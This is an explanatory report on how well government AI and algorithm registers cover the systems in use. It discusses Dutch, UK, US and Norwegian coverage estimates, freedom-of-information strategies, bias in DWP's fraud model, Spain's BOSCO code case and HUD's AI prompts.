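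Some of these omissions count against the agencies more than others. Das and colleagues list the register's main fields, which include the system's description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and supplier. None of the fields they list is for staff training, human review or error rates. Leaving these out is a structural omission, caused by the register's design, and doesn't show that staff are untrained. The register does have a field for data sources, but 24.4% of the systems have no specified data practices. Where an agency left that field empty, this is a reporting omission, and it is fair to ask why. Das and colleagues did not audit the systems, so they cannot say whether the records are accurate.

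German experience suggests that adding the missing fields to a register isn't enough. Peljto and colleagues turned Lorenz's proposal into a checklist and applied it to two platforms. MaKI, the "marketplace of AI opportunities", covers public administration and describes itself as a central transparency register. Plattform Lernende Systeme mainly presents AI research and applications. The researchers rated each item as fully met, partly met, not met or impossible for outsiders to judge. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system analysed, with no explanation. The other platform has no such fields, and its entry form accepts arbitrary text. The empty MaKI fields are more informative than the checklist totals, because the checklist weights every item equally and so counts a missing logo as much as a missing rights assessment.

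Agencies can also fill in a field without revealing much. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, ACM, told NL Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because the details could undermine its supervision of companies. The motive is reasonable, but outsiders will struggle to prove such a description wrong.

### Do registers make a difference?

The dispute over registers began within weeks of their launch in Amsterdam and Helsinki. In a 2020 editorial, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them for treating AI as an ordinary public utility that its users can watch. As Cath and Jansen quote him, the fact that "someone may be watching is sufficient to make a positive difference" to what officials do with AI. On this view, a register can work even with few readers, because officials who expect scrutiny will avoid uses that are hard to defend.

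Cath and Jansen replied that watching those in power is often not enough to hold them to account. They argued that a small group of underfunded experts, campaigners and journalists has to turn transparency into accountability, and that many of them were investigating public algorithms before the registers existed. The cities chose what to list, and in 2021 they listed mostly uncontroversial systems and nothing from welfare or law enforcement. Cath and Jansen compared this to security theatre, meaning visible measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They also objected that a register starts from the assumption that AI will be used, when a city should first ask whether it needs the system at all. Still, they called the registers a laudable first step and hoped they would succeed.

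Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Cath and Jansen doubted that the two cities would ever list their most sensitive systems. Avola's record shows that at least one Dutch municipality has since registered a high-risk welfare tool. But Peljto and colleagues found no federal police systems on the German platforms, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

The best evidence on how people use registers is Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025). She interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands from oversight authorities, watchdog groups and public organisations that run registers, and analysed 33 policy documents. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful. This is a problem for Floridi's argument, because officials may stop worrying about scrutiny once they learn that the likely readers have little use for the information. It is also a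 problem for the UK, because in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study that informed the ATRS, members of the public expected journalists and researchers to examine the information for them.

But Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers may discipline public organisations from within. According to Peljto and colleagues, she found that filling in a record makes civil servants think about whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Interviews can show that such an effect is plausible, but not how large it is, and people who run registers have some incentive to believe that registers are useful. A list of systems that agencies changed or abandoned because of a question on the form would be stronger evidence.

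The disciplining effect may not depend on publication. The UK guidance recommends completing a record even for a tool that is too sensitive to disclose, because doing so helps the team think through the tool's risks. If unpublished records improved systems as much as published ones, the benefit would come from answering the questions rather than from public scrutiny. Researchers could test this by comparing what teams changed after completing published and unpublished records.

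*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the UK government had published 125 records by April 2026. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it analysed how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. Its progress page mentions "insights" for future reporting but gives no results. Trust is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a false record can reassure people. To find out whether the records are true, the service would have to check a sample of them against the tools, the case files and the accounts of people who use the tools.

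## Finding the systems and facts that registers leave out

Checking records one at a time can't reveal a system that has no record. To find out how much is missing, a checker has to estimate the register's coverage, the share of in-scope systems that it lists. Most governments have no register. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, while only three had a compulsory list of uses and ten more had a voluntary one.

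A high response rate does not guarantee a complete register. Nearly all of California's state agencies answered the first survey of high-risk systems, yet the resulting list included none of the systems in use. A single contract or staff manual for COMPAS, the prisoner-assessment software, would have been enough to show that the list was wrong. The second list did include some systems, but it still depends on how each agency interprets the law, and more questioning might add others.

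### Comparing a register with a second list

The basic method is to take another list of an organisation's systems, look for each entry in the register and find out why some aren't there. Every kind of second list has its own gaps:

- An auditor's survey can include systems that nobody has publicised, but it relies on what organisations know and admit.
- Procurement notices show what an office bought. They miss software that its own staff wrote and AI features that a supplier added to a product the office already had.
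- Replies to freedom-of-information requests can answer a precise question, as long as the official who replies knows what colleagues use.
- Researchers and journalists can compile an inventory without the agency's help, but they will find the systems that made the news more easily than the others.

A system that is on the second list but not in the register isn't necessarily an error. The checker has to establish the reason.

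| Why there seems to be no record | What would establish this | Does it lower coverage? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is outside the register's scope | The scope rule, applied to what the system does in that office | No |
| The office never used the system or has stopped using it | Dated logs or a cancelled contract | Only if the register has to include pilots or retired systems |
| The record uses another name | The same supplier, office and purpose | No |
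| The law allows the office to withhold the record | The legal ground, ideally confirmed by someone who can see the record | Yes, but the office has broken no rule |
| The office overlooked or hid the system | Proof that it is in scope and in use, with no exemption | Yes |

Records for systems that are out of scope also need to be removed from the register's total before calculating its coverage. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, published by DSIT, the UK's technology department, gives the example of a tool that sends internal diary invitations, which needs no record because it has no effect on the public. But the guidance also lets teams voluntarily publish records for tools that don't meet the criteria. Suppose a register has 100 records, 20 of them voluntary, and 160 systems are in scope. Its coverage is 80 out of 160, or 50%. Including the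 voluntary records would give 62.5%.

### The Dutch survey of 2024

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of AI in 70 central government organisations, summarised in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. The organisations reported 433 systems they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register.

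The 5% is a share of all 433 systems, so it doesn't measure the register's coverage of systems in regular use. Of the 433, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves at most 125 in regular use. Dutch agencies can register a system before they deploy it but don't have to. If all 22 registered systems were in regular use, the register contained a little under a fifth of such systems.

Counting only systems that directly affect the public could change the figure even more. About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on the public. If the same was true of the systems in regular use, only about 42 of them affected the public directly, and the 22 registered systems could have been about half of those. The 22 could also have been mostly old experiments. To narrow this range, a checker would need to know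 the stage and purpose of each registered system.

The survey may have missed systems too, since it relied on the organisations' own reports. The police reported the most systems in use, 23, followed by the Employee Insurance Agency with 10, while 14 organisations said they used no AI. Some of the 14 may not have known about a tool that one of their teams had adopted.

The court was also concerned about how organisations classified their systems, most of which they rated "minimal risk" under the new EU rules. These rules place extra requirements on high-risk AI. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out that the government assesses its own risks and has an incentive to choose the lowest category to avoid some of the requirements. The survey doesn't show how many organisations chose a lower category for this reason. But organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities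 against the risks for more than half of their systems, so some of the "minimal risk" ratings were probably based on little analysis.

When a register concentrates on high-risk systems, a system wrongly rated below the threshold can be missing from it entirely. The agency can still truthfully report that it has published every system it classified as high-risk. A checker should therefore ask for the systems just below the threshold and the reasons for their ratings, as well as the high-risk list.

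### What has changed in the Netherlands

The Dutch register has grown quickly. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to parliament published in Officiële bekendmakingen, and Das and Guha collected 1,507 in the summer of 2026. Updating the court's 5% figure would still require repeating its survey of AI in central government, because the register also contains municipal systems and simple rule-based software, which the survey did not count.

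In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient and that this left too little oversight of high-risk uses, according to the summary in PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). Several ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. They also had to plan for "impactful" algorithms, meaning those that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government classifies those people.

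The ministries' replies vary a good deal:

- Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry, reported that the Tax Administration had no high-risk systems and 84 impactful ones. Officials had dealt with 39 of the 84, or 46%. The separate benefits agency would not complete its registrations until 2026.
- Ministerie van OCW, the education ministry, had identified no high-risk AI, but some of its services had not finished looking. It planned to have all impactful algorithms in the register by 1 July 2026.
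- Ministerie van Defensie, the defence ministry, wrote that it currently knew of no high-risk systems. Some of its units were still searching, and if they found any, the ministry would then consider whether it could publish them.
- Ministerie van EZ, the economics ministry, had registered two high-risk systems, ten impactful ones and nine that it published for other reasons.

The zeros may be correct, because "high-risk" is a legal category that many government algorithms fall outside. But a zero from a ministry that is still searching is weak evidence, as it was in California. The Tax Administration's 84 impactful algorithms are more useful to an outsider, who can compare that total with the number of published records. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since urged the new cabinet to invest in the register. It also reports that smaller organisations tend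 to fall behind on transparency because they have few staff to manage the technology. A second list that covers only large ministries would not reveal this problem.

### Why the UK can publish every identified tool and still lack a total

Britain's register started more slowly. By March 2024 public bodies had published only seven ATRS records, none of them from the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions, according to the *ATRS joint letter* (2024) from Public Law Project, a legal charity. Government Digital Service reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Das and Guha found 133 in the summer of 2026.

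The government also met its target of publishing records, by the end of 2025, for all the in-scope tools it had identified in departments as of March 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. But those records don't cover every AI tool in government. On 13 February 2026, the minister Ian Murray was asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which covers only some tools, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers. On 24 February, an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using. Murray gave no number and replied that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool", according to the same site's *Government Departments* (2026).

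The government's statements are compatible because the target covered only tools that were within the scope of the ATRS and that departments had identified by March 2025. It also excluded the public bodies attached to departments. Suppose a department uses 200 AI tools, of which 50 are in scope, and its officials identify 30 of the 50. If they publish all 30, they have met the target. The register would then list 60% of the department's in-scope tools and 15% of all its AI tools, but it would not show the total of 200.

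The important unknown is how departments searched for AI tools. An outsider can ask each department whom it questioned, whether it went through its contracts and software licences, and which tools it considered but judged out of scope. The last answer is probably the most informative, because it separates tools the department deliberately excluded from those nobody thought about.

Murray also said that the government enforces the standard through funding. Before a team receives money for a tool within the scope, it has to commit to publishing a record. This is a sensible place for a check, since few projects can avoid the budget process. The check may still miss a tool that staff build within an existing budget, or a new AI feature in software that the department already pays for. A team may also fail to publish the record it promised, so the checker should compare approved spending requests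 with published records.

Departments can answer some questions even without a central count. In November 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it used any open-weight AI model (one that anyone can download and run) from a developer based in China. It replied eight days later that it did not, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The reply is specific enough to be proved wrong, but it gives no details of how the department checked. Its staff may know which models they run themselves but not which ones are inside a supplier's product. Someone who asked every department the same question, and asked about suppliers too, could build a second list for the whole government.

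### Estimating what is on neither list

A second list will be incomplete too, so some systems will be on neither. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. To count the fish in a pond, they catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

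For AI systems, let *A* be the number in a national register, *B* the number in an independent collection and *M* the number in both. If the collection is a fair sample of all *N* systems in the country, the register should contain the same share of the collection as it does of all systems:

*M* / *B* = *A* / *N*, and therefore *N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

Das and Guha provide the numbers for this estimate but don't make it themselves. They compared national registers with two international collections, including Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers public-sector technology projects in Europe. They used titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions to find 490 pairs of records that might describe the same system, then reviewed the pairs by hand and accepted 81. The table applies the formula to the four countries whose registers they compared with Public Sector Tech Watch.

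| Country | National register (*A*) | Tech Watch (*B*) | In both (*M*) | Share of Tech Watch records also in the register | Estimated total (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 73.8% | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21.3% | 565 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4.4% | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5.4% | 28,131 |

The method fails with the other collection, which had between two and ten records for each country compared. The four comparisons produced one match in total.

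### How far to trust the estimates

Norway's estimate looks reasonable but is probably too low. The two lists together contain 196 different records, so the estimate implies that about 46 systems are on neither. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a system no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of public projects. A project with a press release and a manager who promotes it is likely to be noticed by compilers of both national registers and international collections. One list may also have copied from the other. Either would produce extra matches, which lower the estimate.

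If Norwegian systems in Tech Watch are *k* times as likely to be in the national register as Norwegian systems in general, the true total is *k* times the estimate. With *k* = 1.5, Norway would have about 364 systems instead of 242, and its register would cover 49% of them instead of 74%. The three counts are not enough to estimate *k*.

Some kinds of system seem easier to find than others. Pilots make up 68.8% of the Norwegian records in Tech Watch that also appear in the national register, but 35.3% of those that don't. This means the register contains 33 of the 39 pilots in Tech Watch but only 15 of the 26 other systems. If Tech Watch is also more likely to include pilots than other systems, the estimate of 242 is too low. Applying the formula separately to pilots and to other systems, then adding the results, would give a better estimate, but a checker would also need the number of pilots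 in the national register.

Missed matches cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Das and Guha warn that they could verify matches but could not tell how many they had missed, because the lists differ in language, names and revision dates, and one list may have three records for what another treats as a single system. If ten more of the Norwegian systems in Tech Watch were in the national register under other names, the estimate would fall to 201. A range of roughly 200 to 360 is therefore a fairer summary for Norway than 242, though the range depends on the values chosen here for the two errors.

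The UK estimate of 2,993 is not usable because it depends on only six matches. If three of those were coincidental, the estimate would be 5,985, and if the researchers had missed six others, it would be 1,496. For Norway, three matches more or fewer would change the estimate by only about 15.

The third reason is that the two British lists have different criteria for inclusion. The ATRS includes algorithmic tools that are not AI, while Das and Guha took from Tech Watch only records with AI as the main technology. The ATRS is compulsory for central departments and some of their public bodies, but Tech Watch is not limited to those organisations. Many systems on one list may therefore have had little or no chance of being on the other. If only 40 of the 135 British systems in Tech Watch belonged in the ATRS, and all six matches were among them, the estimate would be 887. If another six matches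 among the 40 had been overlooked, it would be 443.

The Dutch figure of 28,131 has the same weaknesses. Six of the nine matched records in the Dutch register are in a stage that comes after development but is separate from the main operational category. Only 3.8% of the unmatched records are in that stage, while 91.5% are operational. The two lists seem to collect largely different things, and this difference makes the formula add thousands of systems that don't exist.

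The comparison can still help find omissions. Tech Watch has 129 British records with no verified counterpart in the ATRS. A checker could look into why each one has no match, such as the system falling outside the ATRS's scope or appearing there under another name. Even ten confirmed omissions would be more useful than an estimate of 2,993, because someone could ask the responsible departments about them.

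An auditor with access to staff can avoid much of the statistical difficulty by picking teams at random, finding every in-scope system they use and looking each one up in the register. If 30 of 50 systems have a record, coverage is about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, or more if the systems are concentrated in a few teams. The auditor doesn't have to assume anything about how two lists were compiled. But the auditor has to search each team thoroughly, and asking the manager for a list would bring back the problem of self-reporting.

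### Facts missing from the records

Finding a record is only useful if it contains the facts that a reader needs. Das and Guha reduced the questions in the registers and collections to 23 comparable fields. Every list names the system and the responsible organisation, 15 give the type of technology, and 14 have a description and the system's stage. The questions that matter most to someone with a complaint are much rarer:

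- Only the US inventory asks how a person can appeal.
- Only the Dutch and US lists ask about risks.
- Only the French and Dutch lists ask for the legal basis.
- Only the French and US lists ask about external evaluation.

The gaps in the other lists are structural omissions.

Das and Guha looked at 187 combinations of a list and a field. In 115 of them (61.5%), every record had an answer, but in 24 (12.8%), fewer than half of the records did. An average across fields can hide a few that are mostly empty, so a checker should check the completion rate of the field that a claim depends on.

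A high completion rate is also easier to reach with a short form, so a government could raise its rate by deleting difficult questions. Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all reached 100%, but Argentina's list has only five of the 23 fields and Singapore's has eight. The US inventory has 21, with an average completion rate of 54.9%. A typical US record therefore has 11 or 12 answers and gives the reader more information than an Argentine record with five, even though it is less complete.

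### How complete the US federal inventory is now

The US inventory is the largest and most detailed of the national lists that Das and Guha examined, but it still has large gaps, including in the field for appeals. Some of those blanks may be legitimate, because agencies have to report on appeals only for "high-impact" uses. The checker should therefore count the blanks for high-impact uses separately from the rest. A blank for a high-impact use is a failure to report. For any other use, the checker should ask why the agency did not classify it as high-impact.

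Early audits found more basic problems, such as the incomplete or inaccurate data that the Government Accountability Office reported in 2023. The inventory's growth since then doesn't show that agencies have solved these problems, because a list can gain thousands of entries and still leave out important systems. There is little independent evidence on the inventory's coverage. One of the two international collections had ten US records, and Das and Guha could match only one to the federal inventory. The other nine could be federal systems that agencies left out, but they could also have been outside the inventory's scope or described too differently to match. Ten records are also too few to estimate coverage.

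The distribution of entries among agencies may be a better guide to where systems are missing. NASA accounts for 14.6% of the inventory, or about 527 entries, and the five agencies with the most entries account for 58.2%. These agencies may use far more AI than the others, but they may also have searched harder, or counted every small use separately where another agency would file one entry for a whole platform. A checker can compare agencies that do similar work, such as two that process applications for benefits. If one lists 150 uses and the other lists four, the second should be able to explain how it searched and what it counted as a use.

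## Obtaining documents through freedom-of-information requests

If a system has no register record, or the record leaves out what matters, an outsider can send the public body a freedom-of-information (FOI) request for internal documents, which it has to release unless an exemption applies. It is better to request a specific document, such as the latest bias test, because the official then has to release it, give a legal reason for withholding it or admit that nobody has done one. An official can answer a general question about whether the system is fair with a reassuring paragraph.

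### What to ask for

These documents can answer most questions about a deployed system.

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and specification | What the office ordered, and any performance the supplier promised | Whether the supplier delivered it |
| User manual or staff instructions | What staff are supposed to do with a score | Whether they do it |
| Impact assessment | Which data the system uses and which risks officials recognised | Whether it describes the current version |
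| Validation or bias report | Error rates and differences between groups | How the system has performed since the test |
| Usage and override counts | How many cases the system handled and how often staff changed the result | Whether staff were right to change it |
| Decommissioning notice | When the office stopped using the system, and perhaps why | What replaced it |

A freedom-of-information request can be refused because it is too broad. In September 2025, the Scottish Government received a request for a list of all AI tools in use or on trial, along with contract details, three years of spending, risk assessments, evaluations and the types of data involved (Scottish Government, 2026). Officials refused most of it because the records were spread across departments with no central system, and finding the information would cost more than £600, the limit above which they don't have to comply.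 They suggested asking about one business area or sending each question separately.

Someone asked Social Security Scotland, the agency that pays Scottish benefits, for evaluation reports and performance targets for two named systems, and for documents about any changes made because of poor performance, from the pilots onwards. According to the agency's *AI performance evaluation and system impact* (2025), it released a pilot assessment, a transparency document and a proof-of-concept report. It also disclosed that it had set no formal targets for the first system, which reads application forms, and had never taken the second beyond a proof of concept.

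Both replies took about a month, and together they raise the question of whether the Scottish Government's AI policy covers this kind of tool. The government wrote that its policy is not to let AI process personal data, but benefit application forms contain a lot of it. A request for the policy document should settle the question.

### Narrowing a request

The best recent evidence on which requests work comes from *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025). It examined 51 requests about automated fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system. The requests were made between 2018 and 2024 through the public website WhatDoTheyKnow. In the early years, requests for specific documents did better than general questions about data analytics. The advice to be specific is sound, although part of the difference may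 be due to more experienced requesters or less sensitive documents, since the study didn't test different wordings of the same request.

1. *Find the system's official name.* Most requests in the study followed a sentence or paragraph in a public document, often DWP's annual report. It helps to repeat the document's wording, because officials use terms such as "data matching" and "risk modelling" loosely.
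2. *Look for earlier requests.* Someone may already have the document, or a less redacted copy of it.
3. *Name the document, the team and the period.* Ask for the date and software version as well, so that the document can be matched to the system in use.
4. *Ask for facts that the office can extract.* British public bodies have to compile figures from their records if this is straightforward, but they don't have to make new judgements. "How many flags did staff reject in March?" is a better question than "How well do staff review the flags?"

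A request to an invented benefits office might read: *For the fraud-scoring tool used by the Northtown office, please send the current staff instructions, the latest bias test, and the monthly numbers of flagged claims and of flags that staff rejected, from January to June 2026.*

### Appealing

Under the UK's main FOI law, a public body should answer a request within 20 working days. A dissatisfied requester first asks the body for an internal review, in which a second official looks at the decision. The requester can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The last step for most people is a tribunal. Scotland has its own law and commissioner. In the US, requesters appeal within the agency and can then sue.

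Appeals are worth considering even for a document that is partly secret. In four of the 51 Department for Work and Pensions cases, the department released documents only after a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office. Others who had requested the same information and accepted the refusal never received it.

On appeal, the tribunal weighs the public interest as it stood when the body should have replied, so later events don't count. If the body has since published something similar, a new request may work better than an appeal. DWP impact assessment 1300 was heavily redacted when first released, and much less redacted when another requester pursued it.

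### What a refusal means

A refusal on grounds of cost means that the records are scattered or hard to extract. It isn't evidence that the office is hiding a system or that the system works badly, but it can show how the office manages its systems. The Scottish Government said that listing its AI tools would take more than £600 of staff time, which makes any general assurance about those tools harder to believe.

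A claim of commercial confidentiality suggests that a supplier, or the public body itself, has business interests to protect, but it has no bearing on accuracy. DWP cited commercial interests among its reasons for refusing requests about its fraud model. Because it told other requesters that its own staff had developed and maintained the model, a requester could reasonably ask whose interests were at stake.

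When DWP refuses a request, it usually cites law enforcement, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. Such a refusal often confirms that the document exists, but it doesn't show that the system catches fraudsters. The exemption applies only if the prejudice to crime prevention is real and the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal decision, describes one such request. In April 2022 Hurfurt, who leads research at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its data protection impact assessments for profiling and machine learning in its fraud intelligence service. DWP refused. It released redacted copies in February 2023, after a caseworker from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) visited to inspect the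 originals, and disclosed more during the tribunal hearing in May 2024.

In March 2026 the tribunal rejected the rest of his appeal, accepting that criminals could combine small details into something useful. It did see weaknesses in DWP's case. The department had given two examples of large benefit frauds, but there was no suggestion that either gang had used knowledge of its data systems. The judges also thought that the assessments confused risks to people's data with risks to the department's systems. But they had read the documents in full and found that most of the redacted text had nothing to do with bias or automated decisions. Hurfurt could not have known this himself, so it helped to have a judge read the originals.

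"No information held" is the most ambiguous answer, because the office may never have created the document or the search may have missed it. Sometimes the absence is itself a finding. When someone asked how long a caseworker must spend on a flagged claim, DWP answered that it prescribes no timescale. At other times the answer is doubtful. When a requester asked in December 2023 for impact assessments of four new fraud models, DWP replied that the exercise had "not commenced", but it had released a redacted assessment of one of them, model 1442, in February of that year. The official who replied may have been thinking only of the equality assessments, which were part of the same request.

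In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner* (2026), Lotz had asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how it chose which claimants to move to a new benefit and when to move them. The Information Commissioner's Office accepted that DWP held nothing beyond what it had already provided. But when the First-tier Tribunal asked specific questions about code, instructions and selection criteria, DWP found further relevant records in three teams, including more than 100 entries in a software-tracking tool. Lotz won on this point but didn't get the information, because extracting the code alone would have taken an estimated 70 hours, against a legal limit of 24 hours for the whole request.

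### DWP's fraud model and its abandoned trials

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests with a high risk of fraud, and a member of staff then decides. The department's annual report said the results of a fairness analysis of this model did not "present any immediate concerns". The charity Public Law Project noted in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department didn't publish those results.

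In August 2024 a requester asked for the fairness assessment, along with DWP's AI strategy and inventory. The department withheld several documents, saying it would publish them later, but released a redacted analysis from February 2024. It had refused two similar requests since completing that analysis.

The 11 pages showed "statistically significant" disparities for every characteristic DWP tested (age, disability, marital status and nationality), according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP had not tested for race or sex. Its analysts nevertheless concluded that there were no immediate concerns, partly because a human makes every decision. The annual report had therefore accurately reported the conclusion but omitted the disparities. Because of the redactions, readers still couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities the model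 flagged more often.

Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) promised to publish analyses of bias in its automated systems after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gave the first full figures, covering the year to March 2025. DWP counts a flag from the model as correct if a member of staff then refuses the advance.

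| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |

Flags on UK and non-UK nationals were correct about equally often, so non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have a request flagged and then approved after a check that found nothing. The typical delay for an approved request was one day. DWP admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and decided to retrain it.

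A flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person, but a reader would miss this by reading only the summary and not the definitions. DWP called the result for couples "good" because they had both fewer flags and fewer correct flags.

The claimed savings have a similar problem. DWP credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in the estimated fraud on advances. But Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's most senior official told the committee the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Other controls had prevented much more. DWP didn't tell Trendall whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

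The documents have not settled whether the model treats people unfairly. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* takes the opposite view and calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias.

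In December 2025 DWP also published a register record for the model but withheld 17 fields under the law-enforcement exemption. One of these is the scale of use, although Big Brother Watch had already reported from internal documents that the model scores almost a million requests a year. Trendall quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, who points out that people can appeal against an FOI refusal but not against a redaction in the register. A requester can get around this by asking for the contents of the withheld fields in an FOI request.

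The Independent reported that other requests had revealed that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had recently presented as examples of AI's potential. These were Aigent, which was meant to speed up decisions on disability benefits, and A-cubed, which was meant to help jobcentre staff find guidance. Dent, a researcher who had sent her own requests, adds in *DWP AI* that A-cubed was originally supposed to use letters between DWP and claimants as well, though staff in the trial were told not to enter personal information. DWP gave no reason for the change, but told Dent that lessons from the trial were going into a new tool, DWP Ask. An announcement of A-cubed that was true when DWP made it would therefore have been misleading a few months later.

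### The source code of BOSCO

In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether applicants qualify for a discount on their bills. The government maintained that BOSCO merely applies the legal criteria, and that anyone can challenge a wrong decision in the normal way. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, requested the program's technical specification, test results, other documents explaining how it works, and the source code.

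In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry for ecological transition to release everything except the code. Civio has since published the functional description and use cases it received. In 2019 it also revealed significant errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio went to court for the code to find out whether there were more errors.

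Two courts ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024. According to the case history in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), they held that the state owns intellectual property in its software. They also relied on a report by a senior industry ministry IT official whose unit manages BOSCO for the ecological transition ministry. According to the report, attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach databases containing tax records, disabilities and the names of domestic violence victims. The second court added that judges could still review each refusal, whatever software had produced it.

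That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an applicant who appeals learns about one decision, while a mistake in the code affects every similar case, including those of people who never appeal. The security argument is more serious. Civio offered a partial answer to it at the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, saying that if it could not have the whole program, it would accept the part that makes the decision, so that it could compare the criteria with the law.

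On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio. According to a published summary of the judgment, it treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. Wisner Glusko (2025) explains in *El impacto del Caso Bosco* that the state has to provide the source code. Civio's timeline ends with the ruling and lists no findings from the code. The errors known so far date from 2019, long before the court recognised a right to the code, so the documents that were easier to obtain were worth requesting first. In a few other cases requesters have obtained a working model, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

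### AI prompts at the US housing department

In 2025 a team at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used AI to look for regulations to abolish. The team belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. One member, Scott Langmack, told staff in an email that "the system" had carried out a "thorough analysis" of the rules relevant to their work and identified sections to remove.

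Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that opposes the administration's policies, asked more than 15 agencies, including HUD, for AI records, such as validation studies, test results, prompts and outputs. According to its *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, HUD released Langmack's email thread from May and June 2025 with an unredacted attachment setting out the steps for staff. The organisation infers that "the system" was an AI tool because the email turned up in a search for AI records. This is plausible, but the email doesn't identify the tool.

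WIRED reported in 2026 that HUD withheld more than 100 other documents, nearly all under an exemption for internal deliberation, which lets officials debate a policy frankly before they adopt it. For some, HUD gave the reason as "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the law contains no AI exemption and that computers don't need candour. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard, saw some merit in HUD's position because an official may work through several prompts while thinking about a problem.

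The dispute could depend on what each document contains. The case for secrecy is weaker for a standard prompt that staff run on hundreds of regulations, which is closer to a work instruction, than for a prompt that records an official's tentative ideas, which resembles an ordinary draft. HUD's list of withheld files includes a "Workflow Prompt Directory", which sounds more like a collection of standard prompts, although the title alone doesn't prove that.

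The list itself suggests that the team wrote prompts for regulatory analysis, and one file, "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx", probably dates from November 2025. But the released records do not show how accurate the analysis was, or whether HUD dropped any particular rule because of it. Some HUD employees told WIRED that colleagues had to comment on the regulations that AI had flagged, while others called the exercise redundant. To test the claim of a "thorough analysis", a checker would need the spreadsheets and the staff's corrections. Democracy Forward is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of its requests.

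### How often requests succeed

Currie and Spring's collection gives a rough idea of the success rate at a department that has strong reasons for secrecy.

| Period in which people sent the requests | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
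| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

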